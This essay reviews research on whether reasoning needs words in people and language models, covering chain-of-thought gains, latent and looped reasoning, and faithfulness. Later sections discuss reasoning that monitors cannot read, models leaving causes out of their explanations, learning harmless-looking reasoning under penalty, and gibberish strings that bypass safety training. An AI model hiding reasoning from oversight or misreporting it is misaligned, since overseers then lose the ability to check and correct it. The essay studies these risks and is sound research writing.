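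The idea that came to Poincaré, like others of its kind, was much shorter than its proof. Ericsson and Simon also distrust stories like his because people often told them many years later. They suggest that a scientist on a journey may return to the problem for a few minutes at a time and then forget doing so.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that taking a break from a problem improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Breaks helped most on tasks that call for many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick, and less on insight puzzles. People benefited more if they had worked on the problem longer beforehand, and less if they spent the break on something demanding.

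If a separate unconscious reasoner did the work, it is not obvious why a demanding task during the break would interfere. The result makes more sense if people return to the problem during the break, as Ericsson and Simon suggest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on verbal insight puzzles an easy task during the break helped more than rest did, even though people at rest had the most freedom to think about the problem. A light distraction may also help people forget a wrong approach. Neither explanation requires a long chain of unconscious steps, and thinking of another use for a brick doesn't either.

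The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made the bolder claim that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so people should make complicated choices after a distraction instead of deliberating. In their experiments, people read many facts about several cars or apartments and then either thought about them or did an unrelated task. Some results favoured the distracted group, but other researchers found the effect only about half the time. Supporters replied that it appears under particular conditions.

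In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) therefore tested 399 students under the conditions that the supporters had identified as best. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. In each set, the best option had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Students deliberated before one choice, either for three minutes or for as long as they liked, and spent three minutes on a word-search puzzle before the other.

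The students chose no better after the puzzle. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also analysed the earlier experiments and found that only small studies had produced positive results, where chance differences between groups can easily look like real effects. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit for doctors' and medical students' decisions.

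Even a reliable advantage would have been weak evidence of hidden serial reasoning. To find the best car in these experiments, a person only has to notice which one has the most good features. She can add them up in any order, or form an overall impression as she reads the list.

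## Language models with and without written reasoning

Psychologists can't completely switch off a person's inner speech, so the effect of verbal reasoning is easier to isolate in a language model. Researchers ask the model the same questions twice, once letting it write out its reasoning and once telling it to answer immediately. They can check that it wrote only the answer the second time, so any computation it did to reach that answer took place inside its forward passes.

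### Which tasks gain from written steps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of this kind from 110 conference papers. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The team then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found a similar pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on a set of school maths problems but were small or absent on common-sense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall).

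On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's text. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and models did even better when a separate program solved their equations. Similarly, in the suppression experiments, people needed inner speech more to keep track of intermediate results than to draw single conclusions.

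The models in those tests wrote out steps because a prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to write out steps through reinforcement learning, which MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes as rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones while the model explores ways to solve a problem. Users can now often choose how much a model writes. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a similar control. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and makes it write about two and a half times as much.

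Newer models still benefit most clearly on technical problems. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), models made three to five times fewer errors about motion and inertia when they reasoned in writing, although one produced 21 times as many tokens. Other results are less favourable:

- **Common sense.** *BrainBench* (2026) finds that extended reasoning helps with questions about social intentions, where a literal reading is misleading. It hurts on some trick questions, because the model can talk itself out of a correct first answer.
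- **Other minds.** In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), long reasoning went with failure on questions about what people believe. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the length improved results, so the length itself was probably part of the problem.
- **Letters and strings.** *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse when it reasoned in writing, and for Gemma4-31B it made almost no difference on tasks it could already do nearly perfectly.

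The results on strings complicate Sprague and colleagues' conclusion, since checking a palindrome is a symbolic task. The benefit of written reasoning seems to depend on whether the task is too long for the model to do in one go, and which tasks are too long changes as models improve.

Even models trained to reason in writing can sometimes do without it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with full reasoning against several attempts that skipped it, on theorems whose proofs a computer could check. On one set, the short attempts produced a correct proof for 36.4% of the theorems, compared with 34.8% for the long one, and used about a quarter as many tokens in total. But a proof is a series of written steps, so the models were still working in writing when they skipped the reasoning.

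In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured more directly how much models can do without written reasoning. Their team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. They then estimated how long a person with a calculator and paper would need for questions that each model answers correctly half the time. For GPT-5.5, that time was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the data are compatible with a doubling time of 167 to 691 days. When models can write out their reasoning, the corresponding figure for software tasks has doubled about every 182 days.

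A task that takes a person three minutes may not require three minutes of step-by-step reasoning. The person might spend the time on twenty separate checks that a model can do in parallel, or on trying to remember a fact that the model has stored. Some of the human times are estimates by another language model. Even so, the trend matters to anyone who relies on reading chains of thought, because models can do a growing range of tasks without leaving a written trace. If the trend continues, the three-minute figure will rise to about 25 minutes by 2030.

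### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

A sharper test of the human analogy uses tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024) chose six such tasks from the psychological literature and built larger versions for models. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

| Task | Answering directly | Writing out reasoning |
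|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as 15 examples | 87.5% correct | 64.4% |
| Find a person's second photograph among five similar faces | 64% correct | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds |
| Judge whether two statements contradict each other | 53.2% correct | 93.9% |
| Estimate the water level at which two tilted cups would spill together | 38% correct | 40% |
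| Choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features (largest quality gap) | 80% correct | 87% |

The parallel held fairly well on the top three tasks. With the letter strings, people can often recognise a pattern they can't state, and asking them to put it into words can make them worse at recognising it. Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested also did worse when they reasoned in writing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The largest reported drop, 36.3 points, is less reliable than the others because it compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasoned before answering, so the team compared it with GPT-4o answering directly.

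The face task is based on verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. All six models did worse when they reasoned in writing, though for one the drop could easily have been due to chance.

The vehicle task shows most clearly how written reasoning can cause failure. One feature of the vehicles predicted the right label eight times out of ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it matched the plates to the earlier feedback and got everything right by the second or third round. When it reasoned in writing, it kept relying on the feature and still got only about eight out of ten after fifteen rounds. People asked to explain the labels make the same mistake. Written reasoning no longer did any harm when the researchers firmly told the models to match licence plates, so the damage came from what the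 models wrote rather than the act of writing.

On the other three tasks, the parallel with people failed for different reasons. People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they are asked to explain how both could be true. The participants in that experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have learned from many logic puzzles, and most models improved or changed little when they reasoned in writing. On the task with the cups, people do better if they imagine tilting them than if they reason in words. Models have no experience of tilting anything, so they had no such skill for written reasoning to interfere with.

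Liu and colleagues suggest that people run out of memory when comparing the apartments, while models can look back at every feature and add up the scores. That may be true, but the human finding came from Dijksterhuis, and a large experiment by Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no sign of it. The parallel may have failed here because deliberation doesn't hurt people's choices in this task either.

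Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that people struggle with are a good place to look for failures in models. They drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none had as large an average drop in performance as their own six tasks. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because many of those comparisons involved mathematics, where written steps usually help. Still, the result shows that knowledge of human thinking can be used to predict something about models. The researchers don't claim that people and models think in the same way, and the prediction doesn't depend on it, because a written description of a face, for example, leaves out much of the detail whether a person or a model writes it.

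*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to tests of unintended prejudice. The theory is that these tests, like the letter strings, measure statistical patterns learned without explicit rules. Written reasoning reduced bias only in some cases, and the experiments showed important limits to the theory.

### Solving times and the length of reasoning

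Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning. MIT News reports that problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The types of problem also fell in a similar order for both, from arithmetic, which took the least time and the fewest tokens, to puzzles about transforming coloured grids, which took the most.

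*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57, within a type of problem, between the time people took and the number of tokens used by DeepSeek-R1, one of the models. Across the seven types the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven points, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank simple sums below grid puzzles.

Critics quickly objected. Vankov and colleagues found that models can write at length about 2 + 2, and that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that the models had learned to be wordy and were not adjusting their effort to the problem. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. De Varda's group replied that they were not claiming the mechanisms were the same.

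Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times stayed at about 0.89 across six types of problem, and they take this as a sign that the match is robust. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, particularly for arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect the correlations to change. A model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose effort setting more than doubles the length of its output, would be a better test.

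Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers versus three, or sums without carrying versus sums with it. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed a similar pattern. General wordiness would not easily produce such a specific match.

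Human response times don't always match the length of models' reasoning. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found no general relation between the two, though they were related for o4-mini in some tests. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a clear relation for at least one model when people and models had to choose the best explanation of some facts. That study also corrected for the extra time people need to read longer questions. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and models both put more effort into harder decisions about whether to remove online posts, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show a shared process.

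These studies show that the same things are often hard for people and models. They don't show whether people use words for the hard parts, because a longer calculation would also take a person more time on an imaginary abacus.

Experiments that remove the written reasoning show more about what it does. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models gather uncertain evidence and then make a decision. Extended reasoning greatly improved how models combined the evidence and made their beliefs change over time much as people's did. It helped much less with choosing what evidence to gather. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* compared models playing games with brain scans of human players. Without written reasoning, the models solved far fewer games, but the study attributed their resemblance to brain activity to how they represented the state of the game, not to their planning.

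### Feeding the numbers back

Written reasoning is useful partly because it carries results from one forward pass to the next, but text may not be the only way to do this. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", that passes on numbers instead of text.

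At the end of each pass, a model's top layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary model uses these numbers to choose a token, then looks up a standard list of numbers for that token and feeds it into the bottom layer. Coconut skips the token and feeds the hidden state itself into the bottom layer. After a fixed number of these passes, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

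The model has to learn to use this route. Hao and colleagues first trained it on problems with full written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two silent passes, trained it again, replaced the next step, and continued until no written steps were left. At each stage, they trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so the silent passes did not have to contain the missing words.

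They tested the method on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards:

| Training method | School maths | Simple logic | Logic with many false trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, but no silent passes | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Silent passes, but no gradual training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

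Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on the harder logic problems. Hao and colleagues explain that a hidden state can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they made the model return to text early to see the probability it gave each option. After one pass without writing, the leading option had a probability of 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to a step that followed from a different option, so the first pass had not committed it to the leading one.

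However, a model given the same gradual training but no silent passes scored 95.5% on these problems, so most of the improvement must have come from the training schedule. School maths is better evidence for the silent passes, which raised the score from 21.6% to 34.1%, although writing out the steps still gave a higher score.

Without the gradual training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. It learned to reason without words only by starting from written solutions, much as abacus users first need an instructor to tell them what the beads stand for. The method is also slow to train because each silent pass depends on the one before, whereas training on written solutions can process all the steps at once because the text already exists.

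### Repeating the layers

In Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the extra computation happens before each token appears. Their model, Huginn, has only eight layers. The first two turn the text into a list of numbers, e. The middle four form a block that runs repeatedly, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. The block starts from random numbers, and on each loop it combines its previous result with the original input:

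new state = R(e, previous state)

R stands for the four layers in the block. Feeding in e on every loop keeps the calculation tied to the question. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random so that the finished model would work with few or many.

More loops helped most on the harder tasks. On a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it came close to its best score with only eight loops. Huginn also wrote out its steps on the maths problems, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

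Looping saves memory but not computation. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, yet training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. Two earlier attempts to train it failed. In one, the model ended up with the same hidden state for every word, and in the other, it learned to ignore the loops, so 32 of them worked no better than one. Huginn also solved far fewer maths problems than the best ordinary model in the comparison, which solved about two-thirds of them but had trained on five times as much text. *Solve the Loop* (2026) still describes models that reason in hidden states as fragile and difficult to train.

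### How far latent reasoning has spread

Methods like Coconut have been hard to scale up. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on a model with 4 billion parameters. However, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier methods fell behind written reasoning above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. The paper's own system, LOTUS, closes the gap at 3 billion parameters and completes the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster.

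LOTUS achieves this partly by training each silent position towards a token from a written solution. When the researchers passed its hidden states through the model's ordinary output layer, they recovered the reasoning steps, including some valid alternatives to those in the written solution. Latent reasoning can therefore be readable, although training a model only to get the right answer might do less to keep its hidden states close to words.

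Looped models have grown in size more quickly. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes one with 20 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2 billion for each token. The earlier looped models listed in the paper had between 1.4 and 3.5 billion.

Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their full designs. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with recurrent depth, the kind of looping that Huginn uses. If so, Astra would be by far the most capable system of this type. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted by Hashim).

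The actual change may be smaller. A looped model is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. For example, it might run 60 layers twice instead of running 120 different layers once. Redwood Research says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. It thinks greater depth could be an important reason, but considers the cause unclear. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so it is not evidence that a leading model can do all its hard reasoning without writing it out.

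Redwood found no model with a public design that reasons in text and has an opaque serial depth above 17,000 operations. Even fairly small latent reasoning models could far exceed that. Some ordinary-looking models are also getting deeper in less obvious ways. Kimi-K3, for example, does more work in sequence within each layer, which Redwood considers somewhat concerning.

### Whether the text reflects the reasoning

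A model can depend on its chain of thought to reach an answer even when that chain of thought omits what determined the answer, as Bürger and colleagues found with medical diagnoses. Because researchers can rerun the same model with one thing changed, they can test for such omissions more thoroughly than Nisbett and Wilson could with shoppers.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought is to alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models' reasoning was cut short, reworded or given inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. If it ignores an inserted mistake, it may have reached its answer another way. Rewording tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording, which could carry information that a human reader would miss.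 The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement of faithfulness.

Researchers can also plant a hint, much as Maier did when he set the cord swinging. For example, a question might include the remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and never mentions the remark, its explanation has left out a cause. *Lie to Me* reports that in one such test, the explanations of three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than those of models without reasoning training. But the test used only hints about the user's opinion, and a model may be more likely to mention an opinion than a leaked answer it wasn't supposed to use.

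*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints, which are artificial. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. At least one answer is wrong, and if the model gives a different, plausible line of reasoning for each, something other than those reasons is probably producing the answers, such as a tendency to say yes. Reasoning models still did this kind of thing, though less often than other models.

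Models also learn to explain themselves from human explanations, so they may describe a method they didn't use. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models add by manipulating helices. The training data for such a model presumably includes many descriptions of carrying the one and almost none of the helix method. If someone asks the model how it did a sum, it will more likely describe carrying the one, regardless of how it computed the answer.

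Anthropic has developed ways to examine a model's layers directly. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes one that translates a model's internal states into readable text. When researchers edited the translations and converted them back into internal states, the model's output changed in some cases, so the translations had captured something that affects the output. But they can also contain false claims. Dubach worries that if developers trained models to have harmless-looking translations, the models might learn to produce them without changing their behavior.

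*What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a later technique, the J-lens. It came from Anthropic's finding that a subset of Claude's internal computations works in a way analogous to one prominent theory of conscious thought. Anthropic did not claim that Claude is conscious. With the J-lens, researchers may be able to compare some of what a model represents internally with what it writes. The only similar check on a person's account of her inner speech is the rather coarse evidence of brain scans.

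### When the text becomes hard to read

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its answer, so a chain of thought that leads to the right answer earns the same reward whether or not a person can follow it. Developers may also penalise length, which encourages the model to leave out whatever it doesn't need. Redwood also says that a model trained on another model's garbled reasoning could produce garbled reasoning too.

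Leading models show early signs of this. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw quotes Anthropic's account of training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long runs in a few training environments. Anthropic saw little sign of deceptive behaviour there. Belshaw describes the models as seemingly inventing an internal language, but Anthropic doesn't claim that in the quoted passage. The odd text could be a code, a shorthand, or clutter that training didn't remove. Researchers could distinguish these by deleting or rewording the odd passages. If the answers stay just as good, the passages were probably clutter.

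If a model developed a shorthand for its written reasoning, it would have a human precedent in inner speech, which Vygotsky described as abbreviated speech with the speaker as its only audience. During training, a model may likewise be the only reader of its own reasoning, which it processes on its next pass.

De Varda told MIT News that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he concluded that the real computation probably takes place in an abstract, nonlinguistic form. The errors show that a right answer need not depend on every line. But many models lose dozens of points on maths problems when they can't write out their reasoning, so some of the lines must help them reach the answer, even if the layers that process and generate those lines don't operate in words.

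Written reasoning can also look normal while its role changes. Developers often make small reasoning models by training them to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. In an experiment that Hu and Wang describe, the small models still wrote long chains of thought, but the length of their reasoning had a correlation of only 0.34 with human solving times, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. The small models had learned to reproduce the look of reasoning better than to recognize when a problem needs more of it.

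## Whether the human evidence carries over to machines

Both sides of the debate about machine reasoning cite evidence about people. Hao and colleagues, who built Coconut, point to the language network's low activity during reasoning as a reason to let models reason in numbers and translate the results into words only when necessary. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) takes the opposite view of the psychology, describing inner speech as having "irreplaceable importance" in human rational thinking.

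### Two arguments from people to machines

Someone who expects machines to think in words could argue like this:

1. People rely on inner speech for their hardest thinking.
2. They rely on it because hard thinking needs words, whoever or whatever is doing it.
3. A model's chain of thought does the job that inner speech does in people.
4. Capable models will therefore do their hardest thinking in words.

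Someone who doubts this could argue:

1. People can solve hard problems with little or no help from language.
2. Hard thinking therefore doesn't need words.
3. If people can do without words, so can machines.
4. Capable models will therefore be able to do their hardest thinking without text.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that people rely on inner speech. Inner speech helps them remember instructions and intermediate results, but two men with severe aphasia could still discover new rules. The philosopher Buckner notes in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that some people report almost no inner speech. If reasoning required it, a substantial part of the population would be unable to reason, which he finds unlikely. He thinks people can do the same task in words, pictures or other media, and that each medium makes some kinds of thinking easier.

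Even if everyone relied on inner speech, the reason might apply only to people. People silently repeat words because remembered sounds fade within a second or two, whereas the text in a model's context doesn't fade. A transformer writes because results from its top layer can return to the bottom layer only as text.

People and models both need to work through some problems in steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures in mathematics, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time cannot be solved in only a few sequential steps, however much work happens in parallel. One example is a standard form of planning under uncertainty. This limit would apply to both brains and chips, but it doesn't show whether the steps have to be in words.

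Some people also reason from machines to humans. FAI's *Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* (2023), a blog post from an American think tank, treats the fact that ChatGPT does better when asked to think step by step as a clue to how humans think. Anyone who accepts this inference can't then cite human thought as independent evidence about models.

Wordless thinking in people is evidence against the claim that all capable cognition is verbal, but the doubters are wrong to assume that machines can do without whatever people can do without. Bats catch insects in the dark, so hunting doesn't require sight in general, but a hawk still needs to see its prey. Showing that a particular model can manage without text requires finding another way for it to carry results forward. Coconut has one, and its test scores are better evidence of what it can do than scans of human brains.

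Hao and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on how people think. Most tokens in a chain of thought just make the text fluent and a few require difficult planning, but a model spends nearly the same computation on each. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of latent reasoning, similarly describes written reasoning as often redundant and limited by the sequential nature of language. These are reasons to expect developers to try alternatives to written reasoning, even if human thought turns out to be entirely verbal.

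*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) draws a different conclusion from the same brain evidence. It proposes using a language model to translate English into a formal language of thought for a separate system to reason in. That reasoning would be nonverbal, but a person who knew the formal language could still read it. So evidence that people think without words doesn't imply that machines' wordless thinking would be unreadable.

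### Holding a wordless state

Brains are recurrent, meaning activity can loop back and affect the same cells again. A person can hold a picture of an abacus in mind for several seconds and keep moving the beads. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers per token and no loop except through the text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a longer text hardly lengthens the longest hidden calculation in a transformer. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, that calculation grows in proportion to (L + T) log D, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the internal vectors. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, a hidden calculation can pass through 60 layers in the transformer, while in the recurrent network it can also take up to 10,000 steps from token to token. If a model could save its internal numbers between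 conversations, work on them further and save them again, L, T and D would no longer limit how deep its hidden calculation could go.

This difference makes the doubters' case weaker about today's standard transformers and stronger about recurrent designs. The abacus expert is a better guide to what a recurrent machine might do, because both can update a wordless state many times before producing any words.

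The difference also affects what a pause can do. Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which Llama models learned to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. With the filler, the models scored between 94% and 100% on two artificial sets of problems that they could not solve without it. Buckner suggests that "um" may similarly give people time for hidden work. But a pause gives a person time for more steps in sequence, whereas a row of dots gives a transformer only more room to work in parallel, because the dots carry no results back to the bottom layer.

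*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a related limit that holds however developers train the transformer. If filler or a restatement of the question replaces the chain of thought, accuracy falls to at most what the model can achieve without the chain's content. On the most serial tasks, accuracy falls to chance.

### Learning mainly from text

Infants solve simple problems before they can speak, so people have ways of thinking that don't come from language. Buckner points out that a model trained only on text lacks bodily experience, stable senses and anything like the visual workspace of human imagination. Such a model has had less opportunity to develop a wordless method like the mental abacus, so it is more likely to reason in words. Training on images, which is now common, reduces this difference between models and people.

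Reinforcement learning pushes models away from readable reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek then retrained it on carefully chosen English examples, and its answers became less accurate, according to Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. If making reasoning readable lowers accuracy, developers have a reason to give up readability.

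A model might also need language to learn to think, even if it doesn't think in language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions, such as exact numbers, that few people could invent alone. A network that learns to predict text has to learn much of the structure of the world that people write about. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Researchers could test this by building such networks.

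Lupyan and colleagues compare the text that models write before answering to inner speech, but they deny that language's influence on thought makes it the medium of thought. A model could learn the concept of momentum from textbooks and then use it within a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. So even a strong case that language is important to thought gives little reason to expect that a model will write its reasoning down.

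### Between inner speech and speaking aloud

Whether a model has inner speech depends partly on the definition. If inner speech is an experience, nobody knows how to check whether a model has it. Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, define it instead as "internal representations with linguistic structure, generated by an agent and accessible to it". They looked for it in an OpenAI model from the time of the first ChatGPT.

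The model answered that it had inner speech, as one would expect from a program that imitates human writing. Mann and Gregory then set it tasks that people usually do by talking to themselves. When asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it answered "Bells" instead of "sleigh". It answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log", but also answered that "shorten" does not rhyme with the invented word "lorten", on the grounds that one has the vowel "o" and the other has "o". Mann and Gregory concluded that an advanced autocomplete program could have produced all these answers, so there was no good reason to credit the model with inner speech.

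That model answered immediately. Newer models write pages of text that they can read but users often can't, which fits most of Mann and Gregory's definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens this hidden text to an inner monologue. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares ordinary chains of thought to thinking out loud, because the model's statements feed back into its reasoning. It makes the comparison with inner speech only for systems that don't output their intermediate steps.

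A chain of thought partly resembles both inner speech and speaking aloud. The model uses it to continue working, but it is also a string of ordinary words that others can record. The comparison matters less than what training rewards. Korbak and colleagues explain that when a user asks an ordinary chatbot to show its steps, those steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In reasoning models, developers usually reward only the final answer, so the chain of thought can contain material that the model has learned to leave out of its answers to users.

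Because a reasoning model's text is partly separate from its public answer, it is potentially more candid than a public statement, but it can also more easily become abbreviated and obscure, as Vygotsky said of inner speech. The separation is incomplete because the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can change the reasoning as well. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning directly, training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable to a reader.

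A chain of thought can also sound like a person talking to herself without serving the same purpose. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks. They sorted its 509 remarks into ten categories, such as plans, exclamations and commands to oneself. The mix closely matched that of 18 Turkish children in free play (a correlation of 0.93) but not that of 32 children with a set building task (0.01). Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between the tasks. Vygotsky claimed that children's private speech helps them to act, but the model had instructions to act like a child and no blocks to move, so the match mainly shows that it has learned what such children say.

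Buckner makes more practical use of the comparison by proposing to treat a language model as one part of an artificial mind, coordinating the other parts as inner speech does in people. His examples include a Google robot called Inner Monologue, in which separate programs describe the scene and report in English whether each action worked. When one block was too heavy to lift, the language model generated a new goal of finding a lighter one. Readable text is part of the design of such a system because the other components depend on it. But the parts that handle vision and movement needn't use words internally, and a developer could later replace the English messages with numbers.

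### Separating language from thought

A fluent chain of thought can make a model seem to reason better than it does. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe the mistake of inferring good thinking from good language as the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They distinguish formal competence, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is", from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. This includes reasoning, knowledge and understanding other people. They base the distinction on evidence from aphasia and brain scans that people use different systems for formal and functional competence.

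Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to GPT-4 were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. They argued that learning to predict the next word is enough to master the first but not necessarily the second. Models have since become far better at mathematics and logic, so this description of their abilities is out of date. The argument about next-word prediction has held up better, because much of the improvement came from rewarding correct solutions instead of predicting more text.

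Lupyan and colleagues reply that separate mechanisms don't make thought independent of language. A model probably uses different circuits to match a verb to its subject and to diagnose a patient, but it learned to diagnose patients from text. This is a convincing argument against the view that language plays no part in acquiring the skill, but it doesn't affect Mahowald and colleagues' warning, since a model could still write a fluent diagnosis that is wrong.

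The division inside models is also less clear than the one in brains. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for it in the models' circuits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the separation is only partial, with no single "language network" for all the formal tasks. However, when researchers applied the brain-scanning test for language areas to 18 models, they found units that respond selectively to language. Disabling those units harmed the models' language far more than disabling random ones.

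Even if a model had entirely separate circuits for grammar and logic, that would not show that it can reason without text. If both sets of circuits are in the same stack of layers, a long logical calculation will still need more sequential steps than the layers can perform.

### Whether the text deserves to be called thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". One of their examples is DeepSeek's report that R1 had an "aha moment" when it wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. A person says "aha" because something has changed in her mind, but they argue that a model's next pass differs from the last only because the text now contains one more token.

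The best evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) comes from transformers trained on mazes, each paired with a step-by-step record of how a standard search program had solved it. The trained models wrote similar records before giving a path, and a program could check whether every step was valid. The validity of a record was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that no record made sense for its maze. These models did as well as the first ones or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the models benefited more from a consistent format than from the meaning of the steps.

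Kambhampati and colleagues propose thinking of intermediate tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A for which

P(success | T + A) > P(success | T).

This formula doesn't require A to make sense to a person. Text can strongly affect a model without meaning anything to the reader. For example, strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training.

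They also describe an experiment in which people saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, beside an answer they could not check. Seeing the reasoning made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The result is a good reason not to show users a chain of thought as proof that an answer is correct.

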